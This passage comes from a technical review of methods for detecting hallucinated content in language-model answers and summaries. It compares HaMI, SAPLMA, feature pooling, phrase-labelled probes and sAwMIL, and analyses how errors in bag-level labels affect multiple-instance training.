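| HaMI with scaling, minus HaMI without | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The gain from scaling is almost the same in both studies, but HaMI's advantage over SAPLMA without scaling disappears in the repeat. Much of that advantage in the original study came from the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. On SQuAD, for example, SAPLMA scored 0.672 with that model and HaMI 0.765. In the repeat, SAPLMA scored 0.866 and HaMI 0.851. The original study may have had a weak SAPLMA result there.

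Results differed on longer answers. Fujikawa and Sato also tested the detectors on answers with a median length of about 740 tokens, counting an answer as wrong if at least 10% of its checked names, dates and other details lacked support from a web search. HaMI scored 0.711 and SAPLMA 0.647 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.665 and 0.637 for the 70-billion-weight model. Scaling made no useful difference for either model, probably because two long answers can agree on most points and still differ in the details that are wrong.

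The long answers are probably more relevant to a developer working with summaries. Errors in these answers can be hundreds of tokens from the end, where a last-token probe may miss them. The lower scores also suggest that results on one-sentence answers overstate how well detection works on longer texts.

### Whether the chosen tokens are the wrong ones

Niu, Haddadi and Pang show examples in which the highest-scoring tokens are in or near the words that give the answer. They don't compare the scores with token labels, so their AUC-ROC figures measure only how well HaMI detects wrong answers.

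HaMI can minimize its loss without locating the wrong token. If it gave every token in wrong answers a score of 1 and every token in correct answers a score of 0, both parts of the loss would be zero. A single peak at the word "Sydney" would give a higher loss because of the smoothness term. If the training data had correct and wrong answers to the same question, scoring every token in the wrong answer high would raise the loss, because the correct answer would share its opening words. But HaMI trains on roughly one answer per question, so the data rarely contains such pairs.

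A detector could produce such nearly uniform scores because the hidden states contain information about the whole question. Orgad and colleagues found that, immediately after the prompt, there was already a strong signal of whether the answer would be correct. A high score on an early token might therefore mean only that the question is hard for the model. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the signal may appear before the first unsupported word, or only after it, as the model processes what it has already written.

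The token-scoring method in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* partly guards against this. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the last word, so the method doesn't count earlier tokens as evidence. This works for statements built from a fixed template, but in a summary someone would first have to find the point at which each claim becomes true or false.

Finer labels let researchers measure directly whether a probe finds the errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in long answers. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. A simple probe trained on the labels reached an AUC-ROC of 0.87 at telling invented details from real ones in answers by Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for a version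 of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones.

Obeso and colleagues also use a form of multiple-instance learning, but with much smaller bags, each a labelled phrase of a few tokens. The label covers the whole phrase, even though perhaps only part of it is wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Their training therefore starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest score in each phrase. Because the phrases are short, even a wrongly chosen token is close to the error.

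Fujikawa and Sato take their long answers from this dataset, so comparing HaMI's token scores with the dataset's labels would take little extra work. They leave finding errors at the token level to future research.

For summaries, Niu, Haddadi and Pang suggest checking each sentence by asking whether the source supports it, and scaling the hidden states by the sentence's similarity to the source. They haven't tested this, and similarity ranked WikiCatSum's sentences backwards. A more direct test could use the news summaries from CH-Wang and colleagues, in which annotators marked the unsupported words. Training HaMI on one label per summary and comparing its token scores with the marked words would show whether the method can detect unsupported content and whether it finds the right tokens.

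## Pooling features or relabelling tokens after HaMI

HaMI scores each token and then combines the scores, an approach called instance-based. Fujikawa and Sato, who repeated its experiments, use a detector that first combines information from all the tokens into one list of numbers and then scores the response once. This approach is called embedding-based because the list is an embedding of the whole bag.

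### Combining features before scoring

The detector works in three steps:

1. A linear layer turns the hidden state hᵢ of each token into 256 numbers, called features, and replaces negative values with 0: uᵢ = max(0, W hᵢ).
2. For each feature j, the detector keeps the highest value on any token: vⱼ = maxᵢ uᵢⱼ.
3. A weighted sum of these maxima gives one logit, z = w₁v₁ + … + w₂₅₆v₂₅₆ + b, and the logistic function converts it to the probability that the response is wrong.

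Yoon Kim used the same pooling to classify sentences in 2014.

Suppose an answer describes the Australian capital as "Canberra, on the coast". Neither "Canberra" nor "coast" is wrong in itself, but the two together are. In a version with only two features, the values might be:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | 0 |
| "coast" | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

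With both weights at 1 and b = −4, the feature maxima give a logit of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, or a probability of 0.88. Each token scored alone has a logit of −1, or a probability of 0.27, so pooling the token scores can't flag the answer. Averaging the features also gives a logit of −1. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the logit at the average, (1.5, 1.5), is always halfway between the logits at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Averaging therefore can't flag this answer without also flagging some answers in which both tokens have the same single feature.

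The example exaggerates the advantage. The hidden state of "coast" already depends on "Canberra", so a single token can carry evidence about the combination.

The weights can also be negative, which lets a feature count as evidence that an answer is right. With HaMI's rule at k = 1, an extra token can only raise an answer's score or leave it unchanged. With feature pooling, an extra token can also lower the score, so the method does not follow the MIL assumption that one bad instance decides the label.

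Fujikawa and Sato varied the number of features their detector used on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA. With one feature, the detector only takes a maximum over single token values, and its AUC-ROC was 0.833. It rose to 0.866 with two features, 0.912 with eight and 0.924 with 256. HaMI without scaling scored 0.865, so two features were enough to match it.

### The argument about dilution

If a feature has the value 3 on two of ten tokens and 0 on the rest, its maximum is 3 and its average is only 0.6. Averaging also weakens the training signal, because each token's gradient is divided by ten. Fujikawa and Sato prove a lower bound on the difference:

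‖∇z_max‖² / ‖∇z_mean‖² ≥ 1 / Σⱼ πⱼ αⱼ² κⱼ².

Here αⱼ is the share of tokens on which feature j is active (above 0), and πⱼ is that feature's share of the squared gradient under maximum pooling. The factor κⱼ compares the lengths of the hidden states on which the feature is active, and equals 1 if the token with the highest feature value also has the longest of these hidden states. If every feature is active on two of ten tokens and all the hidden states have the same length, the squared gradient is at least 25 times as large with maximum pooling.

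They connect this to the margin m, which is the logit for a wrong answer and the negative of the logit for a correct one, so it is positive when the detector is right. A small training step of size η on one response raises that response's margin by about η‖∇z‖² / (1 + eᵐ), so a larger gradient means a larger increase.

Fujikawa and Sato say these results apply narrowly. The margin result covers each response after an update on that response alone, whereas real training updates one set of weights shared by all responses. The gradient bound compares the two rules at identical weights and doesn't describe how training proceeds. They also bound the capacity of detectors that pool before or after extracting features, but say the bounds don't show which order generalises better.

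Their measurements suggest that features are less sparse than the argument implies. On short answers, the typical feature is active on 71% to 100% of tokens, and the median bound is only 1.2 to 1.7. On long answers, it is active on about half the tokens, and the bound is 2.1 to 2.5. The measured ratios are larger, about 3 to 6 on short answers and 15 to 17 on long ones.

Even those ratios may matter little, because the detectors train with the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Making every gradient four times larger would barely change the training, so any benefit has to come from which tokens the gradients reach.

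An experiment by Fujikawa and Sato gives better evidence for extracting features first. When they took the maximum of the raw hidden states and applied the network afterwards, it did worse than averaging in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they extracted features first, the maximum did better than averaging in all twelve. The order changed the results for averaging by at most 0.002.

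### When scaling widens HaMI's margins

Fujikawa and Sato also ask why HaMI improves when it multiplies an answer's hidden states by 1 + λP, where P is the share of sampled answers that agree with it. In a trained HaMI network, they find that scaling lowers the answer's logit:

new logit = old logit − λPC,

where C measures how strongly the logit responds to the scaling. A lower logit widens the margin of a correct answer and narrows that of a wrong one. Let γ be the average of PC over correct answers divided by its average over wrong ones. Scaling then widens the average margin if

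(number of correct answers) / (number of wrong answers) > 1/γ.

For Llama-3.1-8B on the TriviaQA test set, PC averages 17.8 for correct answers and 7.1 for wrong ones, so γ is 2.5. The condition then requires at least 0.40 correct answers for each wrong one, and the test set has 3.26. The condition holds in all twelve settings. It comes closest to failing for the same model on SQuAD, where the ratio is 0.52 and the threshold is 0.39.

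However, the theorem covers scaling in a fixed network, whereas the scaled and unscaled HaMI detectors are trained separately. Fujikawa and Sato also note that it does not cover ranking or AUC-ROC. Subtracting 1 from every logit on TriviaQA would widen the average margin by 0.53, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones, but would not change the ranking.

A simpler explanation is that P is already a good detector. Ranking answers by P alone gives an AUC-ROC of 0.883 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, higher than the 0.865 of HaMI without scaling. In the other eleven settings, P alone gives between 0.79 and 0.85. Scaling passes that information to the network, which can combine it with the hidden states to reach 0.923.

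### Accuracy and speed on short answers

The table gives AUC-ROC on the four question-answering datasets. The last two columns are for the same detector with the average or the maximum of each feature.

| Model and dataset | SAPLMA | HaMI | HaMI, scaled | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.827 |
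| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, TriviaQA | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.936 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, SQuAD | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Natural Questions | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, BioASQ | 0.880 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.913 |
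| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, SQuAD | 0.866 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Natural Questions | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, BioASQ | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.884 |

The maximum beats both the average and unscaled HaMI in every row. It is roughly even with scaled HaMI. When Fujikawa and Sato resampled the test questions to allow for chance, the maximum was clearly better in three settings and clearly worse in one, with no clear difference in the other eight.

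The practical advantage of feature pooling over scaled HaMI is speed. The detector updates a running maximum for each feature as the language model writes, which adds a median of 0.5% to the response time. Scaled HaMI takes 7 to 34 times as long as generating the answer alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average time rises from 0.40 to 13.73 seconds, most of it spent waiting for a second language model to group the sampled answers by meaning. A faster grouping method would narrow the gap, but generating the four extra answers would still take several times as long as generating the first. Without scaling, HaMI is as fast as feature pooling.

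Sampling does help with unfamiliar questions. Fujikawa and Sato trained each detector on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. AUC-ROC was lower than when they trained on the test dataset's own questions, by an average of 0.036 for the maximum, 0.046 for unscaled HaMI and 0.019 for scaled HaMI. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ, the maximum's AUC-ROC fell from 0.899 to 0.779. Scaled HaMI uses agreement between samples, which is measured on the new answers and so depends less on the training questions.

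### Long answers

HaMI beat SAPLMA on long answers (about 740 tokens) to prompts from LongFact and its extension LongFact++. Fujikawa and Sato trained each detector on 1,000 of these answers and tested it on 1,500.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| SAPLMA | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI, scaled | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Average of each feature | 0.759 | 0.739 |
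| Maximum of each feature | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| Log-sum-exp of token scores | 0.784 | 0.752 |

A third fixed-position probe, which learns to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, was close to guessing, at 0.493 and 0.534.

The maximum leads HaMI by more than 0.07 for both models. For the larger model, the average ties with the maximum, although it should do especially badly on answers this long if dilution were the main problem with averaging. The labels may explain the tie. An answer is labelled wrong only if at least 10% of its checked details are bad, and the median answer has 13 or 14, so one bad detail is not enough. The label therefore depends on a proportion, as in LLP, which suits averaging better than the MIL assumption would.

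The method in the last row, a softened maximum with a learned sharpness, pools scores for individual tokens, as HaMI does, but performs at least as well as feature pooling on long answers. On short answers, it averages 0.877, compared with 0.888 for the maximum of each feature and 0.857 for unscaled HaMI. Much of the improvement over HaMI may therefore come from a better pooling function and loss, and a developer could adopt both and keep token scores.

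### Tracing a score back to tokens

Without token scores, it is harder for a reviewer to tell which part of a summary to check. Feature pooling lets the reviewer partly reconstruct them, because each maximum comes from a particular token. A token's contribution to the logit is the sum of wⱼvⱼ over the features whose maximum it supplies, and these contributions add up exactly to the logit minus the constant b. In the Canberra example, each of the two tokens contributes 3.

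These contributions are hard to use as error scores. They depend on the rest of the answer, since a token contributes nothing to a feature if another token has a slightly higher value. Deleting a token doesn't remove its whole contribution, because the second-highest value takes its place. Nothing in training tests whether the tokens with large contributions are the wrong ones.

For summaries, a compromise would be to pool the features within each sentence, score each sentence once, and take the highest score, since a high score here marks an error. This could combine evidence from different tokens within a sentence while still giving every sentence a score. Fujikawa and Sato don't test this.

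### Probes trained on labelled phrases

Obeso and colleagues created LongFact++ to get token labels directly. They expanded the 2,280 LongFact prompts about tenfold, adding prompts on biographies and legal cases, requests for citations, and detailed questions on topics from medicine to art history. The prompts elicit answers full of names, dates and figures, which Claude 4 Sonnet checks.

The labelling procedure was tested on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors. It found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The labels record whether a detail is true according to the web, so they can't be used directly to train a summary checker.

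The probe's loss has one part for single tokens and one for the highest score in each labelled phrase. With p for the probability that a token is part of an invented detail, and 1 as the label for invented details, it is

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max of pᵢ in phrase s).

CE is cross-entropy, and aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 for all others. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

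Suppose the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the phrase's four tokens, "born", "in", "20" and "02", have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Before weighting, the token losses add up to 6.57, mostly because "born", "in" and "20" have low scores. The phrase loss is only 0.36, because "02" has a high score. Once ω is close to 1, the probe no longer has to give high scores to the correct words.

At ω = 1, tokens outside the labelled phrases have no effect on the loss, so nothing directly keeps their scores low. The main AUC-ROC figures cover only labelled phrases, so they would miss false alarms elsewhere in an answer.

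Training small additions to the language model's layers along with the linear probe raises the probe's AUC-ROC on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B from 0.87 to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the sound details, the linear probe alone finds 65% of the invented ones, and the version with the additions finds 72%. The linear probe does equally well on medical answers from HealthBench, which were not in its training data.

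These figures aren't comparable with the 0.74 to 0.78 that feature pooling achieves on LongFact++, because one task is to judge phrases and the other is to judge whole answers. The closest comparison comes from probes trained on short trivia answers, whose only label is a verdict on the single detail that answers the question. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on labelled long answers, at every size of training set. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05. Some of the 0.10 gap may come from the change in length and style rather than from the finer labels. A fairer test would train two probes on the same long answers, one with a single label per answer and the other with phrase labels, and compare them on phrases.

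Phrase labels are expensive, but they can be reused across models. A probe for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model performed about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02.

Focusing on details also misses errors in how they relate to each other. An answer may name a real senator and a real treaty but invent the senator's opposition to the treaty. The labelling procedure sometimes handles this by marking the whole clause, which makes the label less precise again.

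*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another source of token labels. A critic model marks the faulty fragments of an answer, and a program matches them to the original words, since the critic may paraphrase what it quotes. The critic repeats this several times to reduce the effect of a single bad critique, but repetition can't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

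### Relabelling tokens and training again

Pseudo-labels, which FRACTAL uses for sentences, can also provide token labels without annotating any tokens. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad present a probe called sAwMIL that relabels tokens in this way. It judges short statements about the world instead of generated summaries, and has three stages:

1. A multiple-instance version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, learns from labels on whole statements. It puts every token of the negative statements on one side and the most informative tokens of the positive statements on the other.
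2. The method pools the tokens of all positive statements and ranks them by score. Tokens in a top share η get a positive label if they come from the part of the statement that settles its truth. All other tokens get a negative label.
3. An ordinary support vector machine trains on these token labels and ignores which statement each token came from.

With 100 positive statements of eight tokens each and η = 0.1, at most 80 of the 800 tokens get a positive label.

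Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that probes need a third class besides true and false. A language model may have no basis for judging a statement, but a two-class probe still labels it true or false. They call a statement true if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and neither otherwise. For the third class, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

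One probe separates true statements from all others, a second does the same for false statements, and a third for statements that are neither. A further model turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with two labels signals doubt, and an empty set means the statement is unlike the examples.

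The tests covered 16 language models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false, and did much worse when applied to all the tokens instead of just the last one. sAwMIL performed about equally well in both cases and transferred better between subjects.

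Part of that advantage comes from the third class. A standard support vector machine trained on the last token with all three classes performed about as well as sAwMIL when it classified only that token. It fell behind when it classified all the tokens and when the subject changed, and these gaps are better evidence for the multiple-instance training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of relabelling from that of the first stage.

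Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the probe's direction for truth affects what a language model writes. They shifted the hidden state just before the decisive words along that direction, then compared the change in probability for the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations with sAwMIL's direction and 0.16 with the direction from a simple probe based on class averages. An existing two-class probe reached 0.41, even though it classified statements less reliably.

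sAwMIL's directions for true and false scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 if two directions lie on the same line and 2 if they are at right angles, so they were not exact opposites. A detector that treats "not true" as "false" could therefore miss part of the signal.

For summaries, the three classes resemble a source that supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The resemblance is limited because a statement the source leaves open can concern a city the language model learned much about in training. The invented names also make the third class easier to recognise, since a probe could score well by detecting unfamiliar words rather than a lack of evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the artificial examples need further validation, and suggest testing on facts that became known only after a model was trained.

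## What errors in the bag labels do

All the training methods so far assume that the bag label is correct, but real labels contain errors. A false alarm is a fully supported summary labelled 0, and a missed fault is a summary labelled 1 despite containing an unsupported sentence.

### How bags magnify small errors

Suppose a language model labels ten-sentence summaries by judging each sentence and flagging the summary if it finds any sentence unsupported. If it misjudges 5% of supported sentences, a fully supported summary keeps its correct label with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about 40% of such summaries are wrongly flagged. *Controlling False Positives in Multiple Instance Learning* (Delgado, 2025) gives the example of bags with 100 instances, where an error rate of only 1% causes a false alarm in 63% of clean bags.

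The model is less likely to pass a faulty summary by mistake when the summary has more unsupported sentences. If the model misses 30% of unsupported sentences and raises false alarms on 5% of supported ones, a ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence passes only if the model misses that sentence and raises no false alarm on the other nine. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.19. With two unsupported sentences, it falls to 0.3² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.06.

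Among 1,000 such summaries, half fully supported and half with one unsupported sentence, the labels would come out like this:

| Summary | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 299 | 201 |
| One unsupported sentence | 95 | 405 |

A third of the flags are false alarms, and 24% of the passed summaries contain a fault. The error rate in the passed summaries is much lower for a sentence scorer, because only 95 of their roughly 3,940 sentences (2.4%) are unsupported.

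Human reviewers who judge a summary as a whole won't follow this arithmetic exactly. They may raise fewer false alarms and miss more faults, especially in long texts.

### From the loss to the pseudo-labels

Suppose all four sentences of the running example, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, are supported but a reviewer flags the summary. Training with the minimum then wrongly lowers the third sentence's score, and training with the product lowers all four. Both rules lower the lowest-scoring sentence most, and that sentence is often a loose paraphrase or a reasonable inference. False alarms therefore train the model to reject supported sentences that are already hard to recognise as supported.

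If the third sentence is unsupported but the reviewer passes the summary, training on the minimum score raises the score of the one sentence that the model correctly scored low. The harm increases as the model improves. Once the model scores that sentence at 0.05, the wrong label produces a loss of 3.00 and a gradient of 0.95, close to the largest possible.

Over many similar summaries, cross-entropy pulls the lowest sentence score towards the share of those summaries labelled 1. With the labels in the table above, the score would settle at about 0.19 for the unsupported sentence in a faulty summary and about 0.60 for the weakest sentence in a supported one. Supported summaries would still rank above faulty ones, so AUC-ROC might hardly change. The usual threshold of 0.5 could fail for longer summaries, however. At fourteen sentences, the same checker would flag more than half of all supported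 summaries, so the scores of their weakest sentences would settle below 0.5. This reasoning assumes that the network can't memorise individual summaries, but a large network can, and may then reproduce the wrong labels exactly.

PsLab, FRACTAL's pseudo-labelling step, turns these errors into definite sentence labels. In a passed summary, even a sentence that the model scored at 0.05 gets a 1. Every flagged summary gets at least one 0, so each false alarm creates at least one wrong sentence label. Even if the first model identified every unsupported sentence in the 405 correctly flagged summaries, a third of the 0s would still be assigned to supported sentences.

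### Reference summaries as supported bags

FRACTAL's supported summaries are unfiltered reference summaries, so the label is wrong for any that contain an unsupported sentence. Makhija and colleagues don't estimate how many such sentences there are. There is reason to expect some, because WikiCatSum and AquaMuSe both pair existing text with documents gathered separately, and the writers may have relied on other sources.

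In the dataset of single-sentence news summaries used in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, about three-quarters of the references contain something that the source doesn't support. Each reference is the opening sentence of an article, and the source is the rest of that article. The rate in FRACTAL's datasets could be far lower. But even if only 5% of reference sentences lacked support, independently of one another, 23% of five-sentence references would have the wrong label. At 10%, 41% would.

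The test sentences come from the same kinds of references, so the errors also distort the results. Suppose a detector's true AUC-ROC is 0.9, but 10% of the test sentences labelled 1 are actually unsupported and the detector scores them like the altered sentences. The measured AUC-ROC is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. A ready-made checker's measured score may drop more than that of a model trained on the same references, because the trained model can learn to accept whatever reference writers tend to add. This could be one reason FRACTAL's entailment model scored only 0.639 on WikiCatSum.

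### Answers labelled by GPT-4.1

HaMI, the token-based detector, uses labels from GPT-4.1. Niu, Haddadi and Pang found that GPT-4.1 erred mostly on answers it had marked as wrong. They had it judge those answers again and dropped any where the two judgments differed.

A second verdict helps only if the errors are partly random. If GPT-4.1 wrongly failed 10% of correct answers and its two verdicts were independent, it would wrongly fail only 1% of correct answers twice. If it wrongly failed the same answers both times, the second verdict would remove none of these errors. The team didn't recheck answers that GPT-4.1 had marked as correct, so the faults it had missed remained. Even the stronger GPT-5.4 missed some errors in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues.

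Filtering also makes the test easier, because disputed answers are likely to be the hardest for a detector. It kept about 400 of the 500 sampled test answers and about 1,900 of the 2,000 training answers. The paper doesn't explain why filtering removed a fifth of the test answers but only a twentieth of the training answers.

### Content that needs outside knowledge

Some apparent label errors are disagreements about what counts as support. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a source that mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket will probably accept the sentence, but another reader may flag it as unsupported.

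The VeriGray benchmark has a separate category, Out-Dependent, for sentences that the source alone doesn't imply but the source and outside knowledge together do. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. These sentences are true, but they are unsupported by the definition used here.

| Category | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source states every event, relation and state in the sentence | 63% |
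| Implicitly supported | The source implies the sentence without stating all of it | 13% |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports it | 11% |
| Contradicting | The source implies that it is false | about 3% |
| Out-Dependent | True given the source and outside knowledge | 8% |
| Ambiguous | The category depends on how one reads the text | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences state no facts. VeriGray has 2,044 sentences in 412 summaries, some from FaithBench and others newly written by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The share of fabricated or contradicting sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for Qwen3-8B, and was about 6% for GPT-5. All the source passages come from FaithBench, which over-represents passages on which detectors disagreed, so summaries of ordinary documents may contain fewer doubtful sentences.

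Two graduate students annotated the sentences, and the second reviewed each label after the first. Ding and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so it's unclear how reliably two people working separately would recognise an Out-Dependent sentence. Five language models also judged every sentence outside the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous categories, and the annotators rechecked a label if at least one model disagreed with it.

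A disagreement over 8% of sentences affects a larger share of summaries. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If the categories were independent from sentence to sentence, 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% of summaries would be free of fabricated and contradicting sentences, but only 0.78⁵ ≈ 29% would also be free of Out-Dependent ones. A reviewer who accepts Out-Dependent sentences and one who rejects them would therefore give opposite labels to about 18% of summaries without either making a mistake, and mixing their labels in one training set would have the same effect as noise.

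This happens in FaithBench. One of its sources mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All of FaithBench's annotators passed the summary, but Ding and colleagues put the sentence in the Out-Dependent category because the source doesn't give the year. GPT-5 and four other language models had consistently low F1 scores on Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, even though they were given the definitions of all the categories.

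### Synthetic errors

FRACTAL's own examples suggest that altering a sentence on purpose doesn't always produce a correct label. An AquaMuSe summary describes the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, who also revived the dance form Bharatanatyam. PaLM 2 replaced the summary's last sentence with one calling her a strong advocate for animal welfare. The woman is evidently Rukmini Devi Arundale, who did campaign for animal welfare. In the WikiCatSum example, PaLM 2 wrote that the gold spangle moth is fairly common in the north of Britain, which is also true.

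FRACTAL doesn't print the source documents, so readers can't check whether they mention either fact. But PaLM 2 was trained on a great deal of web text, and it can produce true statements about a subject that web documents are also likely to contain. If the source supports a replacement and nothing else in the summary is wrong, the flag is a false alarm. Such facts might also help explain why altered sentences in WikiCatSum tend to be closer to the source than intact ones. A replacement can also change the meaning only slightly. In the Arundale summary, "worked for" the revival of traditional arts became "advocated for" it, which many reviewers would accept.

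The second problem is a difference in style. The reference text in the moth example is entirely in lower case, with a space before every comma. Both of PaLM 2's sentences have commas attached to the preceding word, and one begins with a capital letter. Unless Makhija and colleagues removed these differences before training, a detector could identify many altered sentences by their punctuation, without using the source. It would also do well on the test set, which contains the same kind of alterations.

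Training and testing a scorer without the source would reveal this shortcut. An AUC-ROC well above 0.5 would mean that the labels can be predicted from the sentences alone. To reduce the problem, PaLM 2 could also paraphrase the intact sentences, so that both classes had the same style.

FRACTAL's long answers and mathematical solutions contain errors that models made unprompted, but its summaries don't, so its results don't show how well a scorer trained on altered summaries would find natural errors. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that natural errors are much harder to detect than deliberate ones. The probe that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on model-written summaries transferred poorly to edited ones.

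### When bag labels are enough

Bags create noise even when every bag label is right, and learning theorists have studied when a model can recover from it. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) reduces MIL to ordinary learning with one-sided label noise, assuming that all instances in all bags are drawn independently from one distribution.

For summaries, the idea would be to take one random sentence from each summary and give it the summary's label. An unsupported sentence always correctly gets a 0, but a supported sentence wrongly gets a 0 if any other sentence in the summary is unsupported. In five-sentence summaries where each sentence has a 10% chance of being unsupported, a supported sentence gets the wrong label with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, regardless of its content. Any method that can learn from labels with this kind of random error can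 therefore learn from bags.

Sentences in a real summary aren't independent draws, because they share a source, a subject and a writer. Ding and colleagues found that whether one sentence was faithful did little to predict whether the next one was, so the sentence labels may be closer to independent than the contents are. But the theorem also requires the error rate to be the same for every supported sentence. If summaries full of figures contain more mistakes, a correct statement of a moth's wingspan will be wrongly labelled 0 more often than a correct statement of its family, and the model may learn to treat figures as a sign of unsupported content.

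Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, drop the independence assumption. They prove that, for classifiers with yes-or-no outputs, the number of labelled bags needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) also allows dependent instances and gives efficient algorithms for certain kinds of classifier. Both guarantees are for labelling new bags, and a classifier can label bags correctly while mislabelling single sentences. Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample in which every bag contains one instance of each class. All the bags have the same label, so the labels give no information about which instance belongs to which class.

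A guarantee for single instances needs a further condition, which Doran and Ray (2014) illustrate with pictures of cutlery in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*. If images are labelled only by whether they contain a spoon, and forks appear in exactly the same images as spoons, a learner can't tell from the labels which object they refer to. For summaries, the condition is that every kind of supported sentence appears in supported summaries at least some fraction γ of the time. If this holds and no unsupported sentence appears in a supported summary, a model can learn to label sentences accurately.

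Doran and Ray's proof still holds when there are false alarms, which only lower γ. Suppose a kind of supported sentence appears in half of supported summaries, and reviewers wrongly flag 40% of those summaries. γ then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The number of examples that is enough to guarantee accurate labels rises by a factor of roughly 1.7, ignoring logarithms. Their bound for a good ranking depends on 1/γ⁴, so it rises almost eightfold. Their experiments needed far fewer examples than such worst-case bounds.

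Missed faults invalidate the proof, because unsupported sentences then appear in summaries labelled 1. A good ranking may still be possible if every kind of unsupported sentence appears in passed summaries less often than every kind of supported sentence. By this reasoning, HaMI's rechecking addressed the less dangerous but more common error.

Doran and Ray also find that copying each bag's label onto its instances can still produce a good ranking, even though it mislabels many of them. Supported sentences are sometimes labelled 1 and unsupported ones never are, so a model trained to predict the copied label tends to score supported sentences higher. In one artificial test, the copied labels gave an AUC-ROC of 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 50%. On 12 image datasets, copying matched the best specialised MIL methods on AUC-ROC but had poor accuracy.

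FRACTAL has no such baseline, because its response-level model trains on whole summaries. The comparison would be especially useful on WikiCatSum, where the bag loss alone scored 0.478, which is below chance. In the main experiment, half the summaries are supported and the flagged ones have fewer intact sentences, so more than half of all intact sentences appear in supported summaries. If that is roughly true of every kind of intact sentence, the ambiguity of the flags doesn't explain the below-chance score, and the pooling function or the training procedure is a more likely cause.

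### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

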